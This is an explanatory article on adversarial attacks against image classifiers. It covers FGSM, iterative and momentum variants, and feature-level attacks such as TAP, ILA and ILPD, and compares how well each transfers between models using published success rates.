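# Feature-level adversarial attacks on image classifiers and how well they transfer between models

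## Adversarial images and transfer between classifiers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Most research concerns photographs and image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes such as "panda" or "gibbon". A picture altered to fool one classifier often fools others, even ones with a different design or different training data. Researchers call this transfer. It lets attackers target a model without access to its internals, by building the picture on a model they do have access to and then submitting it to the target.

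However, images from the simplest attacks, which target a classifier's final output, can fool that classifier nearly every time but rarely fool a different one. Since about 2018, researchers have tried to improve transfer by targeting the values computed in the network's middle layers instead.

### From pixels to a class

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, has three colour values per pixel, so the input x holds 150,528 numbers, each usually a whole number from 0 to 255. The network processes these numbers in a series of layers. Each layer combines its inputs using learned weights, applies a simple non-linear function, and passes the results, called intermediate features, to the next layer.

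The last layer produces the logits, one score z for each class. On ImageNet, the standard collection of test photographs, there are 1,000 classes and so 1,000 logits. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. Engineers mostly measure its error with the cross-entropy loss, J(x, y) = −log p(y), where x is the image, y is its true class and p(y) is the probability the network gives that class. The loss is about 0.1 when p(y) is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p(y) is 0.01. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to increase it.

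### The budget and the objective

The best-known example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labeled a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then raised or lowered the input values by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step in an 8-bit image. The altered image looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labeled it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

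An attacker with no limit could simply replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon, so every attack comes with a perturbation budget, the largest change it may make. The usual budget caps the change to any single value:

‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x′ is the altered image and the symbol on the left stands for the largest difference between the two images at any one position. Work on transfer commonly sets ε to 16/255, which lets a colour value change by up to 16 of its 255 steps. This limit is much looser than the one in the panda example. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, note that transfer attacks normally need larger perturbations than attacks on a model whose internals the attacker can see. They also found that the changes made by two attacks under the same limit can differ a good deal in how visible they are.

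With the budget ε fixed, the standard attack searches the images x′ within ε of x for the one with the highest loss J(x′, y). This attack is untargeted, because any wrong class will do. A targeted attack instead minimises the loss for a class the attacker chooses. Both use an output objective, which is a goal measured on the network's final scores or on the loss computed from them. Attacks can also use goals measured on intermediate features.

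Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small changes suffice using a single weighted sum, w·x. Adding a perturbation η to x changes the sum by w·η. If each entry of η is capped at size ε, the sum increases most when every entry has size ε and the same sign as the matching weight. The increase is then εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight, so it grows with n even though the cap stays the same. With 150,528 inputs, an average weight size of 0.01 and a cap of 0.007 on the change to each input, the sum increases by about 10.5.

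### Three ways to climb the loss

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that their usual building blocks behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies it in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓJ contains one number for each input value, which measures how fast the loss would rise if that value increased. Backpropagation, which is already used in training, computes all of these numbers in a single pass. The sign function keeps only their signs, so every value with a nonzero gradient changes by the full ε. For a linear classifier with two classes, this is the most damaging perturbation that changes no value by more than ε. On a simple linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, FGSM raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%, with ε at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

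For a deep network the gradient is only a local guide, and a single long step can overshoot. The iterative version, I-FGSM, takes T short steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x₀ = x, xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)))

The clip function moves any value that differs from the original by more than ε back to the ε limit. A common setting is ten steps of 1.6/255, which add up to 16/255. Projected gradient descent (PGD), another common attack, is closely related. Zhao and colleagues write their PGD baseline with the same signed-gradient step and cross-entropy loss.

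A third method adds memory. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, introduced MI-FGSM, which keeps a running total g of past gradients, starting from zero, and steps in the direction of the total:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁))

Dividing by ‖∇ₓJ‖₁, the sum of the gradient's absolute values, puts each step's gradient on the same scale, since raw gradients vary a lot in size between steps. The decay factor μ sets how much weight earlier gradients keep. The method reduces to I-FGSM when μ = 0. When μ = 1, it adds up all the normalised gradients so far, and Dong and colleagues found that transfer peaked around this value. They won both attack contests at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference with this method, and it remains the usual starting point for newer attacks.

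### Surrogates, victims and success rates

All three methods need gradients, so the attacker must have the weights of a model. If that model is also the one under attack, the attack is white-box. An attacker who can only send inputs and read outputs can use a query-based attack. Some query-based attacks use the scores the model returns, and others use only the predicted label. They can take many queries, and the model's owner may notice a large number of unusual ones. In a transfer attack, the attacker avoids these queries by building the adversarial image on a surrogate model and then trying the finished image on the victim model.

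Early work on adversarial images in neural networks already reported transfer. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and co-workers found that networks with different architectures, or trained on different subsets of the data, often misclassified the same altered images. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed that networks trained on the same task come to resemble the same linear classifier, so changing an image in a direction that causes errors in one also causes errors in the others. They tested this by building adversarial examples on a deep network and showing them to two shallow classifiers. When the deep network and a shallow linear classifier both erred, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The figure for a strongly non-linear shallow classifier was 54.3%. The gap fits the explanation, though the researchers granted that it did not account for every error that transferred.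 The models were small by later standards, and the research question has since shifted from whether examples transfer to how often.

The usual measure of transfer is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial examples that the victim misclassifies. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, instead use a "fooling rate" that counts only the examples that fooled the surrogate. The choice can matter a lot for FGSM, which often fails to fool the surrogate, but it hardly matters for attacks that nearly always do.

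A less obvious problem is that an attack's success rate can include mistakes the classifier would have made anyway. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, a network trained on adversarial examples to resist attacks misclassified 22.2% of the unaltered images. PGD's "success rate" against that network was 22.1%, so the overall error rate shows no effect from the attack.

### Overfitting to the surrogate

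*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested the three attacks under the same conditions, with 1,000 ImageNet-style images, a budget of 16/255, ten steps for the iterative methods, and ResNet-50 as the surrogate. ResNet-50, VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks, which scan an image with small learned filters. The vision transformer (ViT) instead cuts the image into patches and computes how each patch relates to the others.

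| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% |
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% |

Going from one step to ten doubles the success rate on the surrogate, ResNet-50, to 99.6%. The rate falls on every other model in the table, by 18 points on VGG-16 and from 11.9% to 7.5% on the transformer. The budget, images and loss are the same in both cases. The extra steps only follow ResNet-50's gradients more closely, and the changes they make to the images help mainly against ResNet-50.

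Dong and colleagues proposed treating transfer as a form of generalisation. A model that fits its training data too closely learns accidents of that data and does worse on new cases. In their analogy, the adversarial example corresponds to the model and the surrogate to the training data. In their terms, FGSM "underfits" the surrogate and I-FGSM "overfits" it. Two good classifiers draw similar but not identical boundaries between classes around a given image, and each has small regions of error that the other lacks. An iterative attack greedily increases the loss near the image, and may well end up in a region where the surrogate errs but the other classifier does not.

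Two of their experiments support this reading. In the first, they built examples on Inception-v3 using one to ten steps. As the steps increased, I-FGSM's success on other models gradually declined, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. The second experiment varied the number of surrogate models, which play the role of training data. With a single surrogate, I-FGSM fooled Inception-v3 at most 37.8% of the time. When the researchers attacked the averaged logits of three surrogates, the same method with the same budget fooled it 72.1% of the time. An example that has to fool three models at once can rely less on the quirks of any one of them.

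Why momentum helps is less settled. Dong and colleagues measured how closely successive perturbations aligned in direction and found MI-FGSM steadier than I-FGSM, which fits the idea that momentum carries the attack past poor local maxima. They also noted that steadier steps make the perturbation larger overall. The cap limits the change to each pixel value separately, so an attack whose steps keep the same direction can push more values to the limit, and some of the gain may come from that alone. Momentum is also only a partial fix. Zhao and colleagues ran momentum attacks for longer and found that they converged within ten steps, after which further steps could make transfer worse.

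The 7.5% may overstate what I-FGSM achieves against the transformer, because a ViT also misclassifies some unaltered images. The one Zhao and colleagues tested got 5.3% of theirs wrong, and if the rate in Wang and colleagues' test was similar, the attack added very little. Transfer to transformers can also be much higher than 7.5%. Under the same cap, PGD from a ResNet-50 reached 21.2% on Zhao and colleagues' ViT, though they used different images and enough steps for the attack to converge, so the two studies' rates are not directly comparable. In Wang and colleagues' own benchmark, a much newer attack that randomly transforms the image while computing gradients reaches 90.6% on the transformer from the same surrogate.

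FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM all try to increase the surrogate's classification loss, and differ only in how they do it. Using this loss is questionable because, as Zhao and colleagues argue, the class information at a network's output is often specific to that model, whereas features from its intermediate layers are more generic.

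## Objectives defined on intermediate features

A classifier can be cut in two at any layer. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, call the first part h, the extractor, which turns an image into that layer's features. The remaining classifier, g, turns the features into logits. Together they make up the whole network:

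f(x) = g(h(x))

An output objective scores an altered image x′ by what comes out of g, and a feature-level objective by what comes out of h. The plainest feature-level objective is the distance between the features of the altered image and those of the original:

maximise ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂ subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The attacker still changes only pixels, under the same cap as before, and produces an ordinary image file that can be tried on any victim model. But the objective no longer depends on the true class y or on any of the weights in g.

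The limit on perturbation size applies to pixels, not directly to features. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (2019) notes that the size of a feature change is not tied to how visible the image change is, so an attacker may be able to enlarge the feature change without affecting the visibility of the image change.

The same search methods also work for feature objectives. By the chain rule, the gradient of either objective with respect to the pixels is Jᵀv, where J holds the derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels and v is the gradient of the objective with respect to the features. With the classification loss, v depends on g and measures how much each feature affects the loss. With half the squared distance, v is h(x′) − h(x), so each step pushes the features further in the direction they have already moved. This vector is zero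 at the start, when x′ = x, so the attack needs a small random change or another loss to start.

Published attacks use different references and measures. Some compare the features of x′ with those of a different image, some follow a guide direction found by an earlier attack, and some weight the features by importance. A workable test for all of them is that an objective is feature-level if the attacker can compute it without g, given any reference features, directions and weights fixed before the attack starts.

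### When distance favours the wrong change

Suppose *h* reduces every image to two features, (*a*, *b*), and *g* computes the panda logit as *a* and the gibbon logit as 2 − *a*. The classifier predicts "panda" whenever *a* is above 1, and *b* has no effect. The original panda photograph has features (2, 1).

| Features | Distance from (2, 1) | Panda logit | Gibbon logit | Loss | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
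| (2, 1), original | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.13 | panda |
| (2, 7) | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.13 | panda |
| (4, 5) | 4.5 | 4 | −2 | 0.002 | panda |
| (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.31 | gibbon |

If all three changes are within the pixel budget, an attack that maximises distance picks (2, 7), which achieves nothing. The second-largest change, (4, 5), makes the classifier more confident in the right answer, and only the smallest change works.

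In real networks, features can change in many ways without affecting the class scores. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) treats a network's prediction as a linear classifier applied to its second-to-last layer. In CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network, that layer has 4,096 features and feeds 1,000 class scores. A linear map from 4,096 numbers to 1,000 sends at least 3,096 independent directions to zero, so changing the features along any of them leaves every score unchanged. This count does not apply to earlier layers, where the rest of the network includes non-linear layers, though those layers can also discard a change. How often real attacks change features along such directions has to be measured.

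Li and colleagues tested how the direction of a feature change matters, using CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Their surrogate and victim were both VGG-19 networks with the same h, so only g differed. Along a direction known to raise the surrogate's loss, larger feature changes did more damage. But a change slightly off that direction (cosine similarity of about 0.90) did less damage than a smaller change exactly along it. Sharing h isolates the effect of direction, though it also leaves out the differences between extractors that affect an ordinary transfer attack.

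Larger feature changes help when they are in a good direction. In the guided attacks of *An Intermediate-level Attack Framework on The Basis of Linear Regression* (2022), settings that changed the features more also had higher success rates.

Zhao and colleagues included a plain distance attack, called AA, in their comparison. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, AA fooled DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, 61.8% of the time, compared with 79.6% for PGD. AA also did worse on VGG-19, 64.1% to 72.7%. They attribute this to the missing classification loss, and note that plain distance disrupts features indiscriminately, although a model's decision normally depends on a small set of them. This explanation fits the panda example but is incomplete, because AA tied with PGD on Inception-v3 and beat it on the vision transformer, 26.1% to 21.2%. Perhaps PGD gains from similarities between the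 later layers of ResNet-50 and its closer relatives, which would help less against a transformer, but the comparison did not test this.

### Copying another image's features

Attacks on features predate the interest in using them for transfer. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, wanted to know whether a small change to one image could give it the internal representation of another. They took a source image s and an unrelated guide image q, and searched for an image x′ that solves

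minimise ‖h(x′) − h(q)‖₂² subject to ‖x′ − s‖∞ < δ

This attack reduces the feature distance instead of increasing it, and uses a second photograph as the reference. Its objective still passes the deletion test because it does not depend on g.

With δ at 10 out of 255, altering an image to match the guide at CaffeNet's second-to-last layer reduced its distance from the guide's features to 12% of the original, on average, compared with 66% at an early convolutional layer. Deeper features were thus much easier to move under the same pixel cap. Although the objective contained no class, CaffeNet gave the altered image the guide's class in 95% of 100 random pairs and never gave it the source's class. Copying a real image's features avoids the problem in the panda example, because g already assigns those features to a different class.

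The researchers repeated the matching on a CaffeNet with random, untrained weights and got similar distances at the deep layer. An attacker can therefore change features a lot even when they encode nothing learned, which is another reason not to assume that a large feature change damages something the network relies on. After fine-tuning CaffeNet on a dataset of photographic styles, the researchers could still match guides using the class scores but often not using the layer before. They suspected that fine-tuning had distorted the features, making Euclidean distance useless as a loss at that layer.

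Transfer was a side result. On average, other networks misclassified 54% of the altered images, though usually not as the guide's class. The study did not test an output attack under the same conditions, so it gives no evidence that the feature attack transfers better. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2018) also note in *Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability* that this earlier work did not aim at transfer.

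### TAP: feature distance at many layers

In 2018 Zhou, Hou and colleagues, in *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, built feature distance into an attack meant to transfer. TAP, as they called it, maximises a sum of three terms:

J(x′) = ℓ(x′, t) + λ Σ_d ‖T(L(x, d)) − T(L(x′, d))‖₂ + η Σᵢ |Rᵢ(x′ − x)|

**Classification loss.** ℓ is the usual cross-entropy loss. For the class t, the researchers used the surrogate's own prediction instead of the true label.

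The feature distance uses L(x, d), the features at layer d, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 so that layers count about equally. The function T replaces each value v with sign(v)·|v|^α, where α is 0.5, so positive values become their square roots. This keeps a few very strong features from dominating the distance. For example, features of 0.81 and 0.01 become 0.9 and 0.1, which reduces their ratio from 81 to 9. The sum runs over all layers of most surrogates, but only over selected layers of the ResNets, which have too many to include them all.

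The smoothness term uses Rᵢ, the average of the pixel changes in a 3-by-3 square around position i. If all nine changes are +16, the average is 16. If they alternate between +16 and −16 in a chessboard pattern, the average is between −2 and +2. Maximising the term favours patches of similar changes. Zhou and colleagues reasoned that convolutional filters average out fine-grained noise from layer to layer, so smoother changes are more likely to survive in another network.

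The weights λ = 0.05 and η = 1,000 were chosen to balance the terms. The search runs five steps of I-FGSM with the perturbation capped at 16.

Their main argument for the feature term was that gradients of the classification loss become extremely small as they propagate back through a deep network. This is only partly convincing, because I-FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient works as well as a large one unless it is lost to rounding.

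The results depended heavily on the surrogate. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, TAP cut the accuracy of Inception-v4 to 22.1%, compared with 67.7% for I-FGSM and 47.3% for MI-FGSM. With Inception-ResNet-v2, TAP and MI-FGSM both cut it to 33.2%. With VGG-16, TAP did slightly worse than I-FGSM, cutting it to 28.1% compared with 24.5%.

Zhou and colleagues also switched the added terms on and off, using Inception-v3 as the surrogate. The feature term alone greatly lowered accuracy on ordinary networks but barely affected networks trained on adversarial examples. The smoothness term alone improved attacks on the adversarially trained networks but was slightly worse than I-FGSM on two of the ordinary ones. They never removed the classification loss, but they raised λ as high as 100, 2,000 times the balanced setting, and found that transfer to ordinary networks became easier as λ grew.

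That last result is hard to reconcile with AA's poor performance, since at such a λ feature distance must far outweigh the classification loss. But the two attacks measure distance at different layers. AA used one middle layer in Zhao and colleagues' test, while TAP sums over many layers, including some close to the output, where a large change is more likely to affect the logits. TAP also used its smoothness term throughout the λ test.

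### Borderline cases

TAP fails the deletion test because its classification loss needs g. Since its objective is mixed, a win over I-FGSM supports adding feature distance to the classification loss, which is a weaker claim than replacing the loss with feature distance. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, TAP beat AA on all four victim models and PGD on three. They credit the classification loss for TAP's results, but the difference in layers confounds that comparison too.

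Attacks on attention maps are harder to classify. An attention map is a heat map of the image regions that most influence a prediction. *Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet* (2020) replaces the cross-entropy loss with a loss on such a map, on the grounds that different networks produce similar maps. Wu, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Samples via Attention*, use attention as an extra term to guide the search. Their maps come from Grad-CAM, which takes a weighted sum of the feature maps at a layer, where each weight comes from the gradient of a class score with respect to that feature map. The feature maps come from h, but the weights depend on g and change with the image, so a loss on these attention maps is only partly feature-level. If the weights were fixed at their values for the original image, the loss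 would become a weighted feature distance, which passes the test.

Other methods alter features only while computing gradients. Li and colleagues' own attack, intermediate-level perturbation decay (ILPD), shrinks the feature change by a factor γ before passing it to g:

maximise L(g(h(x) + (h(x′) − h(x))/γ), y)

In the panda example with γ = 2, if an image has features (0.5, 1), g receives (1.25, 1) and still classifies it as a panda. To change the class at half strength, the attack has to push a below 0. The surrogate processes the finished image at full strength, where the gibbon logit then leads by more than 2. Changing b does not raise the loss. ILPD thus encourages large feature changes, but only in directions that raise the classification loss. Because it maximizes that loss, it is an output objective. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, ILPD changed the features less than a guided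 feature attack did but raised the victim's loss further, to 4.54 compared with 4.08.

Clean Feature Mixup, from *Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (Byun, Kwon and colleagues, 2023), also uses an output objective, since it aims to raise the target class's logit. It mixes stored features from unaltered images into randomly chosen deeper layers of the surrogate. Features from the same image pull the prediction back towards the true class, and those from another image usually pull it towards a different one. The attack has to succeed despite this interference, which makes it less likely to rely on a few features.

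Surveys classify these attacks differently. Gu and colleagues place TAP under changes to model components, while Zhao and colleagues place it under feature disruption. Wang and colleagues put TAP, the Grad-CAM attack and ILPD under "advanced objective functions". That category also includes an attack that only rescales confidences and logits, so the category's average success rate does not measure how well feature-level objectives transfer.

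## Intermediate-level attacks that follow a guide direction

An attack that maximises plain feature distance enlarges whichever feature change is easiest to enlarge, whether or not it affects the prediction. The Intermediate Level Attack (ILA) uses an ordinary attack to find a promising direction first. Huang and colleagues described the idea in 2018 and published the full method a year later, in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*. It has three steps:

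1. Run an ordinary attack, such as I-FGSM, on the surrogate to get a first adversarial image x′.
2. At one layer, record how that attack changed the features. This change, v = h(x′) − h(x), is the guide.
3. Return to the original image x and search, within the same pixel budget, for a second image x″ whose feature change reaches as far as possible along the guide.

The last step solves

maximise v · (h(x″) − h(x)) subject to ‖x″ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

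The paper calls the negative of this dot product the projection loss. Strictly, the projection is the dot product divided by the length of v, but that length is constant during the search, so both versions have the same solution.

The gradient of this objective with respect to the features is v at every step. Because it is not zero at the original image, the search can start there without a random change. The second search never uses g, the later part of the network, which makes ILA a feature-level attack. ILA still benefits indirectly from the classification loss, which the first attack used to find the guide.

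In the panda example, suppose the first attack moved the features from (2, 1) to (0.5, 1), so the guide is (−1.5, 0). The guide rules out the move to (2, 7), which plain distance ranked first, because its projection is 0. It also rules out the move to (4, 5), which made the classifier more confident in "panda", because its projection is −2.

### Trading direction for size

Huang and colleagues treated the first attack's direction as a hint because it transfers far better than random noise. They did not expect it to be the best direction for transfer, so they were willing to depart from it somewhat to get a larger feature change.

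The table uses a guide of (3, 4), which has length 5, and three feature changes that the pixel budget allows. The last three columns show a second version of the objective.

| Feature change | Length | Cosine with guide | Projection | Flexible, α = 0.01 | Flexible, α = 1 | Flexible, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3.6, 4.8) | 6.0 | 1.00 | 6.0 | 1.01 | 2.20 | 4.60 |
| (5, 5) | 7.1 | 0.99 | 7.0 | 1.00 | 2.40 | 5.23 |
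| (8, 0) | 8.0 | 0.60 | 4.8 | 0.62 | 2.20 | 5.40 |

The first change follows the guide exactly. The second is about 8 degrees off but longer, and its projection is higher, at 7. The third is the longest, but it is 53 degrees off, so it projects to only 4.8, less than the guide's length. ILA would therefore choose the second change, (5, 5).

The projection fixes the exchange rate between size and direction. The flexible loss, the paper's second variant, lets the attacker set it:

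maximise α · ‖h(x″) − h(x)‖₂ / ‖v‖₂ + cos(h(x″) − h(x), v)

A small α favours the change that follows the guide exactly, and a large α favours (8, 0). On CIFAR-10, with the best settings for both variants, the flexible loss lowered the accuracy of each of three victim models by 1.1 or 1.2 points more than the projection did. The best α differed between models and took a lot of tuning to find, so most later work uses the projection.

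### Weaker on the surrogate, stronger on the victims

The main tests used four CIFAR-10 networks, which classified between 94.6% and 95.6% of the unaltered test images correctly. Each pixel value could change by at most 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 4/255. The ordinary attack ran for 20 steps. ILA ran for 10, using a guide from a 10-step run of the same attack, so both methods used 20 steps in total. The researchers chose ILA's layer from measurements on the surrogate alone.

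The table gives each network's accuracy on the altered images, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Network | MI-FGSM | ILA after MI-FGSM | I-FGSM | ILA after I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (surrogate) | 5.7% | 11.3% | 3.3% | 7.6% |
| SENet18 | 33.8% | 30.6% | 44.4% | 27.5% |
| DenseNet121 | 35.1% | 30.4% | 45.8% | 27.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 45.1% | 37.7% | 58.6% | 35.8% |

With MI-FGSM, ILA lowers accuracy by 3.2 points on SENet18 and 7.4 points on GoogLeNet. Accuracy on the surrogate, ResNet18, rises from 5.7% to 11.3%, but this doesn't matter to the attacker, whose goal is to fool other models. A likely reason for both results is that MI-FGSM overfits to ResNet18's class boundaries. ILA's second search can drop pixel changes that matter only for those boundaries and use the same budget to enlarge the feature change. If other networks compute similar features, the larger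 change disrupts them too.

Raising the step size of MI-FGSM, which has no feature-level objective, can also strengthen the attack on one model while weakening it on another. When Huang and colleagues raised it from 0.002 to 0.008, ResNet18's accuracy fell from 5.9% to 0.6%, but SENet18's rose from 35.0% to 43.0%.

ILA does not always weaken the attack on the surrogate. With DenseNet121 as the surrogate, it lowered accuracy on all four networks, and DenseNet121's own accuracy fell from 6.4% to 4.0%. When the researchers applied ILA to ResNet18's last layer, the surrogate's accuracy fell to 2.3%, compared with 5.7% under MI-FGSM. They suspect that the projection is an easier objective to optimise. The weaker attack on ResNet18 therefore seems to come from using an earlier layer, which worked better against the victim models, rather than from the projection itself.

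An attack that transfers better by itself can be a worse guide for ILA. MI-FGSM transfers better than I-FGSM, yet ILA does better after I-FGSM on all three victim models. ILA's largest gains followed attacks that hardly transfer. DeepFool, which looks for roughly the smallest change that crosses a class boundary, left SENet18 at 87.4% accuracy, and ILA lowered this to 43.7%. Much of that gain may come from ILA using more of the allowed pixel change than DeepFool did.

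The researchers also tested ILA on ImageNet after two attacks designed for transfer. TAP adds feature distance to the classification loss. DI²-FGSM creates "diverse inputs" by randomly resizing and padding the image while computing gradients, so that the perturbation depends less on exact pixel positions. The surrogate was Inception-v3, and the perturbation cap was 0.06, or about 15/255. After TAP, ILA lowered Inception-v4's accuracy from 21.5% to 16.3% and Inception-ResNet-v2's from 26.0% to 21.7%. After DI²-FGSM, it lowered them from 50.2% to 26.7% and from 54.6% to 29.3%, respectively.

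These figures measure what ILA adds to each attack, so they do not compare ILA and TAP from the same starting point. The researchers reimplemented TAP because its code was not public. They label the ILA results "optimal", which in their CIFAR-10 tests meant choosing the layer by checking results on the victim models. A real attacker could not do this, but the choice rarely made much difference to transfer on CIFAR-10.

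### Learning the guide from every step

ILA uses only the final image from the first attack. Li, Guo and Chen (2020), in *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack*, found that an earlier image is often a better guide. They ran I-FGSM for different numbers of steps and passed each result to ILA, using a VGG-19 and a wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. ILA transferred best when I-FGSM had run for about ten steps and became less successful with longer runs, even though these helped I-FGSM alone. They concluded that images from earlier steps overfit the surrogate less.

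Their own attack uses all the steps. After step t, the first attack has produced features hₜ and a classification loss lₜ. The researchers fit a linear map, with one weight per feature, that predicts the loss from the feature change:

minimise Σₜ (w · (hₜ − h₀) − lₜ)² + λ‖w‖²

The second search maximises w · (h(x″) − h(x)), the loss the map predicts, so w replaces ILA's guide. Ten steps and the original image supply only 11 data points for a very large number of weights, so many maps fit them perfectly. The λ term determines which map is chosen by favouring small weights.

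When λ is very large, w points in the direction of a simple sum:

Σₜ lₜ(hₜ − h₀)

This method sums the feature changes from all steps, weighting each by its loss. Suppose three steps change the features by (0, 1), (2, 3) and (3, 4), with losses of 1, 2 and 3. ILA uses the last change, (3, 4), as its guide. The weighted sum is (13, 19), which points slightly more towards the second feature than ILA's guide does. With only one step, the sum is a multiple of ILA's guide, so ILA is a special case of this method.

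Early changes are much shorter than later ones, so they would have little influence on the sum. The researchers therefore scaled each change to length 1 first. In the example, this gives a guide of roughly (2.9, 5.1), which is further towards the early steps. Scaling improved the results only slightly, raising the success rate on VGG-19 for attacks from the wide ResNet from 85.27% to 85.53%.

Tuning λ also added little. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, the average success rate on four CIFAR-100 victims was 79.55% at the best λ and 79.38% at an infinite λ, where the method reduces to the weighted sum. Li, Guo and Chen used the infinite setting in their main tests. On the same victims, ILA reached 77.49% and I-FGSM reached 43.11%.

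The ImageNet experiments used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and averaged attack success over ten victim models, with a perturbation cap of 0.03 (about 8/255). In these results, higher figures mean a stronger attack.

| First attack | Alone | With ILA | With the learned guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 25.25% | 56.45% | 60.42% |
| PGD | 29.01% | 57.64% | 60.79% |
| MI-FGSM | 34.85% | 54.36% | 57.54% |
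| TAP | 42.88% | 62.93% | 64.21% |

Most of the improvement comes from ILA's projection, and the learned guide adds 1 to 4 points. The difference almost disappears at a cap of 0.1, where both methods succeed about 95% of the time after I-FGSM. MI-FGSM is again a worse guide than I-FGSM, even though it transfers better on its own.

The researchers argued that several guides may raise the surrogate's loss about equally while allowing feature changes of very different sizes, and that the one that allows the largest change should transfer best. Their measurements on ResNet-50 fit this, as the learned guide produced larger feature changes than ILA with a slightly lower classification loss. The success rate on the surrogate fell from 99.96% to 99.90%. A later extension, *ILA-DA*, improves ILA by adding image transformations.

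### Testing size and direction separately

The projection rewards size and direction together, so we can't tell from ILA's success whether it needs both. *An Intermediate-level Attack Framework on The Basis of Linear Regression*, a follow-up from the same group, tested each separately, again attacking ten ImageNet victims from ResNet-50, with perturbations capped at 8/255. I-FGSM succeeded 27.46% of the time, ILA 60.02% and the learned guide 63.38%.

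The researchers divided the feature change by its length so that the score depended only on its direction and no longer on its size. The average success rate with the learned guide fell to 25.66%, slightly below that of I-FGSM. Following a good direction gave no advantage over I-FGSM unless the attack also enlarged the feature change.

To test whether the guide's direction matters, they added random noise to the image and fitted the linear map to the resulting features and losses. The attack still enlarged the feature change along this random guide, to an average of as much as 2,078 compared with 1,921 for I-FGSM, but its transfer success rate was at most 21.25%. Some of these attacks were also weaker on the surrogate, where success fell to about 91%, but that drop is too small to explain the poor transfer.

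The choice of regression method also affected the guide. Support vector regression, another way to fit a linear map, did about as well as the original method, at 64.01%. A method that sets many weights to zero reached only 50.07%, probably because it leaves fewer directions in which to change the features.

### Does drifting from the guide weaken the attack?

Huang and colleagues accepted some drift from the guide to get a larger change in the features. Li and colleagues argued in 2023 that the larger change isn't worth the drift. In the earlier example, (5, 5) and (4.2, 5.6) both project to 7 on the guide (3, 4), so ILA scores them equally. But only the second follows the guide exactly, and Li and colleagues expected it to do more damage.

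Their test with two VGG-19 networks that share an extractor supports this. ILA's changes in that test were slightly off the guide direction and did less damage than smaller changes exactly along it. More generally, among changes with similar projections onto the guide, those further from it raised the victim's loss less.

ILA transfers far better than the attack it starts from, even with drift. The guide is that first attack's own feature change, so the first attack has no drift. The claim is that a similarly large feature change without drift would transfer better still. However, there may be no image within the pixel budget that produces such a change, so preventing drift could make ILA's feature change much smaller.

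Intermediate-level perturbation decay (ILPD) avoids this problem by combining the two searches. Its guide is the shrunken feature change that it passes to g, and the full change points in the same direction but is exactly γ times as long. Because the attack computes both from the same image, the full change can always be achieved within the pixel budget and cannot drift from the guide direction.

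ILPD does not guarantee that the full change raises the loss more than the shrunken one. Because the later layers are not linear, a change ten times as large may not raise the loss ten times as much, and the link between the size of the change and the loss becomes less reliable as γ grows. Li and colleagues therefore kept γ between 2 and 10 in their main tests. The best value they tried was 10 on ImageNet and about 3.3 on CIFAR-10.

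They compared ILPD with the later version of the learned-guide attack, known as ILA++:

| Test | I-FGSM | ILA++ | ILPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, from ResNet-50 to 13 victims, cap 8/255 | 22.36% | 46.99% | 57.06% |
| CIFAR-10, from VGG-19 to 7 victims, cap 4/255 | 48.62% | 58.94% | 62.82% |

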